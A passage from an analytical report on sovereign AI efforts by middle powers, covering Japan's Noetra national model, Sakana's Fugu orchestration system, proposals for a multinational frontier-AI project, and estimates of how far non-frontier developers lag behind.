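The evidence so far suggests that hosting data centres is not leading to independent capability. It could if Abu Dhabi gave a permanent team a guaranteed block of chips for several years. Abu Dhabi has had the money to do this since 2023, but its largest from-scratch training run whose compute can be estimated is still several hundred times too small to match the 2026 frontier, or perhaps 170 times at best. Emirati teams will more likely continue to produce open models about a year behind the frontier, despite having some of the world's most powerful computers nearby.

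## Japan: a national model and a system built on foreign ones

The Gulf states have bought large computers without getting strong models of their own. Japan is trying two other routes. Its government is paying a new company, Noetra, to train a national model from scratch, while the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI sells Fugu Ultra, a system that directs other companies' models. Sakana says Fugu Ultra performs as well as Mythos Preview, the predecessor of the Anthropic model that foreign users lost access to in June.

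### Noetra's money and chips

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda set up Noetra in spring 2026, and each took a stake of more than 10%. At the time, the company aimed to overtake the leading American and Chinese firms, according to the Jiji Press report *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. On 30 June the industry ministry announced ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) in aid, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). Asia Times puts the total at about ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years, well above the $3.5 billion that Korea plans to invest in its frontier project. By mid-July Noetra had 44 investors, including steelmakers, banks, robot makers and Sakana.

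Noetra will start on machines that Japanese companies already run. It then plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at a new site, with construction starting in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, according to the partners' joint statement, Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. If each chip matches eight H100s, as assumed for Korea's order, the site will have 220,000 H100-equivalents. 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), a Taiwanese report that places it in Sakai, near Osaka, ranks it with the largest in the world. It would have less than a third of the computing power that Amazon's Indiana site already has. Still, in 90 days at 40% utilisation it could perform

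220,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is more than the reference figure for a 2026 frontier model. At the 10–15% of peak speed that A.X K1 seems to have achieved, the total would be 3 to 5 × 10²⁶. A run that started the day the system opened would finish in September 2028. By then, at the growth rates used for the European gigafactories, frontier runs would be 5 to 25 times larger than the higher figure.

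The subsidy may not cover the chips. At the $285,000 per chip that Korea has budgeted, 27,500 chips would cost $7.8 billion, more than the subsidy's five-year total. Either Japan will pay a lower price or the investors will have to contribute a lot. The research firm IDC (2026) expects most of the money to go into building infrastructure, which would leave little public money for researchers and data. Much of the research team consists of engineers on loan from the member companies, Preferred Networks and a national research institute. People on loan eventually return to their employers, so Noetra may never have a permanent team like those at the Chinese labs.

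### The timetable

| Date | Planned step |
| --- | --- |
| In phases from the year ending March 2027 | A reasoning model with strong Japanese |
| June 2028 | The new site opens |
| By March 2029 | A model that handles text, images, video and audio |
| By March 2031 | A model that understands space and physical properties, for use in robots |

In December 2026 the project is therefore mostly a plan. The new site does not exist, and the deadline for starting to release models is less than four months away. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* puts the reasoning model in fiscal 2027, up to a year after that deadline. The article calls the subsidy one of the biggest single bets any government has made on domestic AI, and says the company receiving it has barely started.

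Noetra plans to build a model of about one trillion parameters by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*. Mistral's Large 4 is already that big, and Kimi K3 is almost three times bigger. Pretraining a model like Large 4 takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, which the new site could do in 16 hours at 40% utilisation. Noetra will need far more compute than that for video and experiments, but the size target still looks modest for the site's computing power. The target was set before most of the investors joined and may grow.

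### What the national model is for

Officials now describe a narrower aim than overtaking the Americans. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, said Japan could succeed by using data from elderly care, disaster response, factories and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Asia Times reports that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI on general models. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that the government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, partly because the country is short of workers.

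The companies involved stress control over data and supply. SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, wants industrial data to be usable securely inside Japan, and NEC's chief executive, Takayuki Morita, argued from economic security. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, talks about offering the world a third option beside the United States and China.

The robotics plan makes more sense than a race to build general-purpose models would. Recordings of how a skilled worker runs a machine tool are not on the public web, so a foreign lab can't easily collect them, and Noetra's investors own a lot of them. But Noetra will have competition at home. IDC notes that in the week Noetra launched, three of its participants, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, committed to build on Nvidia's open robotics models. IDC regards the two efforts as complementary, since Noetra's computing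 power will help to scale the same Nvidia software. If Noetra is late, though, its most important customers will already have working models built on Nvidia's.

### PLaMo and Rakuten's models

The Japanese company Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B from scratch in 2024, with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. If the model used all its parameters on every token, pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/800 of a 2026 frontier run. The company described it as competitive on Japanese tasks with GPT-4, which was then 19 months old, so PLaMo was about a year and a half behind GPT-4 in the language it was built for. Axios calls PLaMo one of the most respected Japanese models and reports that its owner has been supplying specialised versions for finance, healthcare and manufacturing.

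Rakuten, the online retailer, built its first language model in 2024 by further training a small Mistral model. In December 2025 it announced a mixture-of-experts model with about 700 billion parameters. A model's size is weak evidence of how much training a company has done, because anyone can start from a large model that someone else has published. Rakuten's models are mainly for Japanese speakers and have gained some use in online shopping and banking.

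### How Fugu Ultra works

Sakana, founded in 2023 by David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito, took a cheaper route. Its Fugu Ultra is a language model that delegates most of the work to a pool of other models. For each task, it writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has a plain-language instruction, the number of the model that should carry it out, and a list of the earlier results that model may read. The user sends one request and gets one answer. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) names Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models in the pool.

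In one test, Fugu Ultra had to set up a server for distributing software packages. It had GPT-5.5 build the server, and GPT-5.5 confirmed that the server could be reached. Fugu Ultra then told Opus 4.8 to list everything that might be wrong. Opus found that the check had succeeded only because an old server process was still running, and GPT-5.5 used this finding to finish the job. The list of results each worker can read matters here because, if every worker sees everything, the later ones tend to follow the first one's path, which Sakana calls "orchestration collapse".

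Sakana trained an existing language model with reinforcement learning. The reward was 0 for a plan the software could not read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for one that led to the right answer.

The faster version, plain Fugu, writes no plan and picks one worker for each input. To train it, Sakana ran every worker several times on questions with known answers. If worker j's average score on a question is r_j, Fugu learns to pick that worker with probability

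p_j = e^(r_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(r_k/τ)

where τ sets how strongly the choice favours the best worker. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and τ = 0.2 (an illustrative value), the probabilities are 79%, 18% and 4%. Sakana then made many slightly altered copies of Fugu, tried them on complete programming jobs, and averaged the most successful ones to get the next version.

All this trains a dispatcher. It takes skill, but it teaches a team little about pretraining a large model.

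### What Sakana measured

Sakana compared Fugu Ultra with three of the models it directs on eleven tests. These are six of them:

| Test | Fugu Ultra | Best worker | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | +3.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +1.2 |
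| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | +0.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.2 |
| MRCRv2 (recall from long texts) | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | −1.2 |

Across all eleven, Fugu Ultra beat the best worker on seven, tied on one and lost on three, with an average gain of 1.5 points. Its average gain over Opus 4.8 alone is 4.2 points, which is a fairer measure of what a customer gets, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best. The workers' scores come mostly from their developers, who may have used different software around the model, so differences of a point or two mean little.

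The comparison with Mythos is weaker. Sakana had no access to Mythos Preview or Fable 5, so it used the published scores, taking the higher where both models had one. *Fugu blends models task by task* puts Fugu Ultra just behind Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro. The first independent testers were less enthusiastic than Sakana and criticised the system's speed and cost, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu adds Nvidia Nemotron*. In Sakana's test of automated AI research, Fugu Ultra's average error was 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model. The gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it is poor evidence that combining models helps with research.

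The general benchmarks also don't measure hacking skill, which is what made Mythos sensitive. Sakana later released Fugu Cyber for this kind of work and reports a score of 86.9% on the CyberGym test, which it calls comparable to Mythos Preview. "Mythos-level" is therefore roughly fair for the public tests Sakana chose, but nobody has shown that it holds for long attacks on real networks.

### What happens if the workers disappear

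Sakana AI launched Fugu in June, shortly after the American order, and marketed it as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The company says in its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, that Fugu routes around any provider that restricts access. That is plausible when one company drops out, but rerouting has a drawback, whose size we can estimate from Fugu's history.

An earlier version, in Sakana AI's April preview of Fugu, directed older models and scored 54.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 53.4 for its best worker, Opus 4.6. By June the best worker's score had risen by 15.8 points and Fugu Ultra's by 19.5, so about four-fifths of Fugu Ultra's gain matches Anthropic's progress. Without Anthropic's models, the best score in the June pool would have been GPT-5.5's 58.6. Adding the 0.8 to 4.5 points by which Fugu Ultra has beaten its best worker would put it at 59 to 63, 11 to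 14 points below its June score.

A broader order would do more damage, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American and Washington could cut off all three named workers at once. Fugu would then have only open-weight models to use and would probably perform about as well as they do, three to five months behind the frontier on public tests, perhaps with a small gain from combining them.

Sakana has been preparing for this by adding Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models to its pool. It says in *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* that version 2.0 of Fugu Ultra does not depend on any individual closed model. Version 2.0 was best or joint best on five of eight tests, one of them Sakana's own, without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra in the pool. But Sakana does not disclose which models Fugu picks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that result came from other closed American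 models.

Users of plain Fugu can exclude particular models from its pool, but Fugu Ultra's pool is fixed because its performance depends on the whole group. Sakana expects to need about two weeks to retrain and test Fugu when a new frontier model comes out. Sakana does not yet offer the system in the EU, so governments there cannot use it.

### Performance, control and the ability to train

Fugu and Noetra are useful to compare because each has what the other lacks. A country can use a system near the frontier without controlling it, so a foreign company or government could take it away. It can also control a system that is not near the frontier, or have both for a while but be unable to train a successor.

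| | Performance near the frontier | Control | Ability to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fugu Ultra | Yes, on public tests | Over the dispatcher, but not over closed workers | Only the dispatcher |
| Downloaded Kimi K3 | Three to five months behind at release | Over that copy | Fine-tuning only |
| PLaMo | No | Yes | Yes, at small scale |
| Noetra's planned model | Unlikely on general tests, possible in robotics | Yes, though new chips need American approval | Yes, if the team stays together |

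Japan may also get the first directly from Washington, without the other two. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay that includes Noetra's programme in its case for national fallback models, cites reports that the US Treasury secretary told the Japanese government that selected banks would get access to Mythos. For as long as the United States agrees, the banks would have a better model than Noetra is likely to produce this decade.

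Sakana seems to have concluded that directing other people's models is not enough. At a symposium on 26 October, Ha said Japanese AI sovereignty rests on pretraining, adapting models to Japanese values, and orchestration, which Fugu does. Sakana already sells Namazu, a set of open-weight models fine-tuned for Japanese. It now plans to pretrain its own series, Sawara, and to release a small version in spring 2027 if all goes well (Sakana AI, 2026). The small model is meant to run on customers' own machines, and a larger one will follow, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026).

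Ha also said that foundation models lose their value faster than almost any other financial asset in history. This is a good reason not to pay for one expensive model, and a stronger reason to fund a team that can keep making them. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) lists factories, government offices and defence agencies as Sawara's intended users. Noetra is also targeting factories, so the two projects may compete for the same customers and for the few engineers in Japan who have pretrained a large model.

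## A shared project: what several middle powers could do together

Japan, South Korea and the EU are each buying their own chips and competing for the few engineers who have trained a very large model. A shared project would let them split the cost of training, the most expensive part of the work. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. An article on the OECD's website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Ten governments could pay to train one model together, and each could run it in its own country.

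Estimates of what a shared frontier AI project would require differ widely. In November 2025, a group led from Oxford argued that computers governments already own or plan to build could support frontier training within a few years. In June 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion.

### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, compare four ways for a country to get frontier AI. A country that imports closed models risks being cut off (they wrote this seven months before the June order). Open models stay behind the frontier, and national champions duplicate one another's spending. They conclude that only a multinational partnership would give its members a frontier model they control at an affordable cost. The 29 contributors include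 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

The plan's possible partners are "bridge powers", meaning countries with strong researchers, data and computing power that could not sustain frontier development alone. It does not name them. The computers it lists are all in the EU, and its chart of world computing power compares the United States and China with the other six members of the G7. Countries could join as founding members or in smaller roles, such as research partner. A few core sites would do most of the work, and managers would not need every member's agreement for each decision. Leaving the list of partners open is diplomatic, but it makes the plan hard to test, because the available chips and researchers depend on who joins.

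The compute sum starts with JUPITER in Germany, which has 24,000 chips, and adds Alice Recoque in France. It then adds five EU gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each, which the group expected by 2027. If Alice Recoque is about as big as JUPITER, the total is

24,000 + 24,000 + 5 × 100,000 ≈ 550,000 chips

The table shows what parts of that pool could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation, assuming each gigafactory chip is a Blackwell worth 2.5 H100s. The third row covers the computing power that the group counted in G7 countries other than the United States.

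| Pool | H100-equivalents | 90-day run (FLOP) | Share of a 2026 frontier run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 15% |
| JUPITER and Alice Recoque | 48,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30% |
| Known clusters in the G7 outside the US, October 2025 | 79,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50% |
| Five gigafactories | 1,250,000 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 800% |

The existing machines are too small for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. JUPITER and Alice Recoque together would need about ten months, during which climate scientists and physicists couldn't use them. The 79,000 figure is certainly too low, because it covers only clusters in an Epoch AI database. The same database lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the whole United States, fewer than OpenAI alone was using two months later. But much of the capacity missing from the database belongs to private companies, which a partnership would have to pay or compel.

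The gigafactories would be large enough, but they are late. The EU now plans seven, and the first phase will probably open around the end of 2028. Even if five full-sized sites were running at the end of 2029, frontier runs would by then be 3 to 36 times larger than the 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the table, at the growth rates used earlier. The 8 × 10²⁷ figure also assumes that five sites in different countries could train one model together. Abecassis and colleagues point to French and British work on distributed training, but concede that concentrated computing power will keep some advantage. They also say that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment, so the slower timetable weakens their plan but doesn't contradict it.

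Their forecast of hardware costs has already proved too low. They started from $3 billion for the leading cluster in 2025 and multiplied by 1.9 a year, which gives $20.6 billion in 2028. Amazon's site in Indiana cost about $35 billion, and chips and servers usually make up 70–80% of the cost of such a site, which would be $25–28 billion. Their forecast of $1.1 billion for a single training run in 2026 has held up better, since it is close to the $0.9 billion estimated earlier for 10²⁷ FLOP at OpenAI's 2025 prices.

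A less ambitious target is much more feasible. Abecassis and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier with far less money, and the models of 2026 are further evidence of this. JUPITER alone could pretrain about ten models like Mistral's Large 4 in 90 days, so Europe's existing public machines could support a joint developer at that level, including many of its experiments, if governments gave the developer a large share of the machines' time for years.

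The group found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count uses Google Scholar's list of people tagged "machine learning" on 25 October 2025. It includes people who emigrated decades ago and people from countries that would never join, such as Russia. Citation counts also favor older, published work, whereas the people who ran the largest training runs of 2026 publish little. The number is therefore a poor estimate of how many people could build a frontier model and might come home to do it, but it does show that a project would have many prominent people to approach.

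### Leicht's price for a serious attempt

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written within days of the order that shut down Mythos and Fable, argues that if the best models bring decisive economic and military advantages, and allies cannot rely on Washington for access, then a country needs its own frontier model, whatever it costs. Leicht would not bet on a new kind of AI that needs fewer chips, because scaling up is the only method known to work. The items below add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion over four years.

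| Item | Cost | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | $275–300 billion | 3 million Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5–6 GW |
| Political costs | $80 billion | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people, including compensation for shares they give up |
| Buyouts | $25 billion | Roughly half of the sector, with firms such as Mistral and Cohere |
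| Early computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and requisitioned public supercomputers |
| Power supply | $13 billion | Grid upgrades and generation ($10 billion), electricity ($3 billion) |
| Coding agents | $3 billion | Access to foreign models for the first 18 months |

Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude. The largest item implies about $50 billion per gigawatt, which matches the $500 billion for 10 gigawatts by 2029 that the Stargate venture announced, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). The electricity figure looks too low, but correcting it would hardly change the total. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical American price, running 5.5 gigawatts all year would cost $3.6 billion.

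Three million chips is five times the 600,000 that all seven EU gigafactories would hold at full size. It equals about 7.5 million H100s, more than four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even so, the project might only just keep up with the frontier. Training one model on every chip for 90 days at 40% utilisation would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A four-year build begun in June 2026 would finish in mid-2030, when frontier runs could use from 4 × 10²⁸ to 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought 2 × 10²⁹ was possible by 2030. Leicht's proposed order is what one American lab had already scheduled, and Leicht expects American labs to order more.

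A company run like a private one would build the model, with about seven founders chosen for their research judgement. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company and would stay out of the technical work. The company would absorb teams from Mistral, Cohere and others but not keep their structures, because Leicht thinks top researchers believe those firms have failed to reach the frontier. The public would own most of the shares at first, as with Airbus, and could sell some later.

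Leicht expects the project to have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of its first clusters coming online. If things go well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. That is fast, but xAI released Grok 3 less than two years after its founding in 2023. Meta's experience shows that money and chips don't guarantee a leading model on schedule.

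The two-year estimate depends heavily on renting computing capacity. At the price Anthropic pays for the Colossus computers, Leicht's $25 billion would rent similar capacity for 20 months. Colossus 1 alone could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in seven weeks at 40% utilisation. However, American companies own most clusters of that size, and American law could require them to end the lease. Without a lease, the first large run could not start until the project's own data centres were ready.

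Leicht does not expect any of this to happen, and presents the essay as both a plan and a demonstration of why nobody will carry it out. In a July interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that a broad group of rich democracies could afford the plan, but that probably no treasury would happily pay for its share. Both claims seem right. The plan would cost $125 billion a year, about 0.4% of the $35 trillion combined economy of America's allies. But Korea's equity for its frontier project, Japan's five-year subsidy for Noetra and the public money planned for the gigafactories add up to about $21 billion, or 4% of the total Leicht asks for.

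### Why construction speed matters more than cheap power

A project that has to build 5 or 6 gigawatts needs to know where to put them. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They added up its costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years and valued later income less than earlier income. They then changed one thing at a time. For an American site worth about $10 billion, they found these losses:

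| Change | Lost value |
| --- | --- |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month once full, and its chips lose value as newer ones appear. Electricity matters less, at under 5% of revenue in the model's American case. Chips and servers make up most of the construction bill and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little.

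The estimated time from project approval to first operation ranges from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 40 in South Korea. Most of the other countries compared take two to three years. Finland and Canada rank just behind the two leaders in overall value, helped by cheap power and cool weather. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in the figures outside the United States, because they rest on a handful of projects in each country and the Emirati figure predates the Iranian attacks.

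A delay would leave a joint project further behind the frontier, since frontier runs may grow between 2.5-fold and fivefold in a year. It would not lose the project the same income, because the project would not sell chip time at first. The model assumes another year between first operation and full capacity, so a German site approved on the first day would reach full capacity after 54 months, which is longer than Leicht's whole programme. Finland, Canada and perhaps Norway are better places to start. Leicht also wants to spread out some sites for political reasons, which will send part of the money to slower places.

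Governments can shorten these times. The main delay is the wait for a grid connection, which can last up to seven years in Germany. Many American developers generate power from gas on site until they are connected, which can save a year or more. Large turbines are scarce, though, and one of the biggest makers is sold out through 2028. Leicht cites Germany's liquefied gas terminals, which took ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, as an example of what Europe can do. A government that treated data centres as a similar emergency could probably finish in under 42 months, but it would need voters to agree that the emergency was real.

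### Getting the chips past Washington

Both plans rely on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues say so in a footnote and add that ending the dependence would take separate investment in chipmaking. Japan, Korea and most of Europe can now buy them without a licence. The US Commerce Department could change that quickly, and a project meant to escape American control would give it a reason to do so.

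Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which wants many competing customers, would argue for the sales, and that American officials would not take the project seriously enough to stop it. If that failed, the members would withhold goods that American AI needs, a tactic Leicht calls a coercion shield. The most important are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The members could then withhold raw materials too, and memory chips if South Korea joined. They would be asking for little, since Washington would only have to keep allowing sales that Nvidia already wants to make.

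In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj points out that ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in past negotiations over export controls and brought more American pressure. Washington can answer a threat over chip machines with threats over defence, finance or trade. guywj adds that no coalition of middle powers has yet tried to pool its leverage. Leicht's essay gives two reasons to expect a better result from the shield. All the members would make the threat together, and Nvidia would lobby for the project because the threat would endanger its supplies.

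An American ban would also take effect faster than a halt to ASML's sales. The ban would stop the next delivery of chips, but chipmakers could keep using the ASML machines they have, so a shortage would probably take a year or more to develop. Halting sales would also hurt the Taiwanese factories that make the project's own chips. The threat to halt sales might deter a careless ban, or one that only some officials wanted. It would be less effective against a government that had decided the project was a security risk, a conclusion that becomes more likely as the project starts to succeed.

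### Keeping the members together

Leicht thinks the core members would likely be the EU, Canada and Australia, with a standing invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Those last three depend on American security guarantees, so Leicht doubts they would reliably join. Their absence would weaken the shield, because Japan and South Korea make much of the memory and chipmaking equipment it would rely on. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access to the models but would not get a full vote.

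Washington could also buy members off one at a time, with data centres or an exemption from export controls. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the G7 leaders have already discussed something like the second offer, a "trusted partners" scheme, in June. To discourage members from leaving, Leicht proposes that they hand over most of their money, staff and sites at the start and lose their shares if they leave early. This would make leaving expensive but also make joining harder, and parliaments dislike paying four years in advance. The $80 billion for political costs is meant to maintain voters' support in the meantime.

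Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus as evidence that states can share large projects for decades, although they accept that an AI project would have to move much faster. They also argue that a model with many owners would be harder to withhold than one controlled by a single government, because partners with different interests would struggle to agree on a ban.

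### Hiring researchers and using coding agents

The blueprint promises "substantial salaries", a public mission and shared governance, without a budget for any of them. Leicht prices the staff in detail:

| Group | Number | Cost over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | About 7 | $2.5 billion |
| Senior researchers | About 150 | $10 billion |
| Technical staff | About 3,000 | $40 billion |
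| Compensation for unvested shares | All hires | $10 billion |

Leicht's staff budget could be tens of billions of dollars too high. Senior researchers would get $5–8 million a year each, which comes to at most $4.8 billion over four years. The technical staff would get an average of $3.3 million a year, two and a half times Anthropic's average pay. Leicht argues that a project that won't be listed on the stock market must pay in cash what the labs pay in shares. But Anthropic's average probably already includes shares, and at that rate 3,000 people would cost about $16 billion over four years.

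Hiring from the labs is mostly a way to get their unpublished knowledge. Leicht calls it a legal sort of industrial espionage and expects it to yield less as labs restrict what their teams share with one another. So a project that hires in 2027 would learn more from each recruit than one that hires in 2029.

Getting access to the labs' coding agents is a separate difficulty. Leicht expects agents to do most of the work at frontier labs in 2027, and says that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones. Leicht proposes paying a premium, looking for a more willing seller such as OpenAI, and offering to run the agents on the project's own chips. The open-weight Kimi K3, released the month after the essay, is a better fallback, and Moonshot had already used it on its own training software. A project using K3 would have tools some months behind those of its rivals,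 which would slow it down but not stop it.

### Bargaining for access first

guywj would build the same coalition but spend nothing on a model at first. The members would pool their strong points (Dutch chip machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise) and bargain for guaranteed access to American models. If the group held together, it could build its own model later. If it broke up, the members would have learned that for much less than $500 billion. This is the more sensible order if building could start later at the same price, but Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*.

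Leicht also prefers bargaining for now, and suggested a version to 80,000 Hours that a single country could try. The country would host data centres for an American lab and in return get the same models at the same time as American customers. The lab would have a reason to lobby against restrictions on that country. The host would have to build about a gigawatt of data centres in 18 to 24 months, which few countries in the Carnegie study could do. Equal access would not have helped in June, when Americans lost Fable too. Leicht would rather deal with the labs directly because a British technology agreement with Washington ran into trouble when American negotiators brought food standards into the talks.

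In 2024, Belfield proposed a different partnership, in which the United States would lead a joint project and its allies would join in return for advanced chips. This would remove the fight over exports and most of the incentive to defect. But unless the allies had a binding right to the model weights, they would rely on the government that issued the June order.

The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the bargaining strategy altogether. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she attacks a later proposal by Leicht to tie European industry to the American labs, and predicts that it would deepen Europe's dependence. Who is right depends on whether the labs would come to need Europe's factories and data as much as Europe needs their models, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

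Governments have so far cooperated on a much smaller scale. Canada presented its AI alliance with Germany at a conference in September (Hogg 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). In October a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to draw up a Middle Power Charter (Tapscott 2026, *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*). The same month, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called on Britain to take the lead. Meanwhile, by Leicht's rule, the price of a joint frontier model had risen to about $600 billion.

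## How long the lag is likely to last

A joint frontier model has been proposed but not built, so the evidence about lag comes from developers working alone. The table lists the main cases. Each score can be compared with that of the best model in the same row, but not with scores in other rows, because the tests differ.

| Developer and model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Score against the best model | Months behind at release |
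| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot (China), Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 trillion | 337 against 368 (92%) | 2 |
| Motif (South Korea), Motif 3 | 1–3 × 10²⁴ | 314 billion | 47 against 63 (75%) | 5–9 |
| Mistral (France), Large 4 | 1–2 × 10²⁵ | 1 trillion | 26 against 58 (45%) | 8–13 |
| SK Telecom (South Korea), A.X K2 | About 2 × 10²⁴ for A.X K1 | 519 billion for A.X K1 | 35 against 63 (56%) | 9–16 |
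| MBZUAI (UAE), K2 Think V2 | About 6 × 10²⁴ | 70 billion | 24 against 50 (48%) | About 14 |
| Sarvam (India), Sarvam 105B | About 0.7 × 10²⁴ | 106 billion | 18 against 50 (36%) | 18 or more |
| Preferred Networks (Japan), PLaMo-100B | About 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | Level with GPT-4 in Japanese, by its own account | 19, in Japanese only |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL (Switzerland), Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 70 billion | No common score | About 24 |

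The newest figures are for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps old and new models on one scale. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

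Mistral's row is less favourable than press reports from launch day, which implied a lag of four to seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Large 4 a score of 26 on the Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 for K3.1 Pro on the same index. If all three scores come from the same version of the index, we can estimate when the frontier reached 26. Mistral's Medium 3.5 scores 5, and it matches OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the frontier climbed evenly from 5 in December 2024 to 58 in September 2026, it passed 26 in August 2025, about 13 months before Large 4 came out. The climb was probably steeper towards the end, since Artificial Analysis picks tests that suit recent models, so the lag could be as short as eight months.

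### What separates the closer from the further

The size of the final training run explains little of the difference in lag between the models in the table. Apertus used between two and seven times as much compute as Motif 3 and was about three times as far behind the frontier. Mistral's Large 4 and Moonshot's K3 used similar amounts, but Mistral's lag is several times as long as Moonshot's.

American companies with plenty of chips show the same thing. Epoch AI publishes dated scores for more than 200 models, from which we can work out when the frontier first reached each score:

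| Model | Release | Score | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6 months |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6 months |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 148.7 | 11 months |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | 143.1 | 14 months |
| Medium 3.5 (Mistral) | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 months |

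The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, or about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Even so, Nvidia's best model in the table was over a year behind, although the company makes the chips that other developers want. Meta had roughly a million H100-equivalents for its AI lab but was slightly further behind than Moonshot, which has far fewer.

The developers near the top have usually trained several large models in quick succession, with the same people and enough chips for experiments between runs, as Moonshot did before K3. Motif, a newcomer that did well in half a year, is an exception and the best reason to think that a small team with a good training recipe can skip some of that practice. Lower-ranked developers were training at large scale for the first time (Apertus, which also had strict data rules), built small models for a particular language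 or price (Sarvam), or were institutes that did not follow one large run with a larger one.

### A formula for the lag

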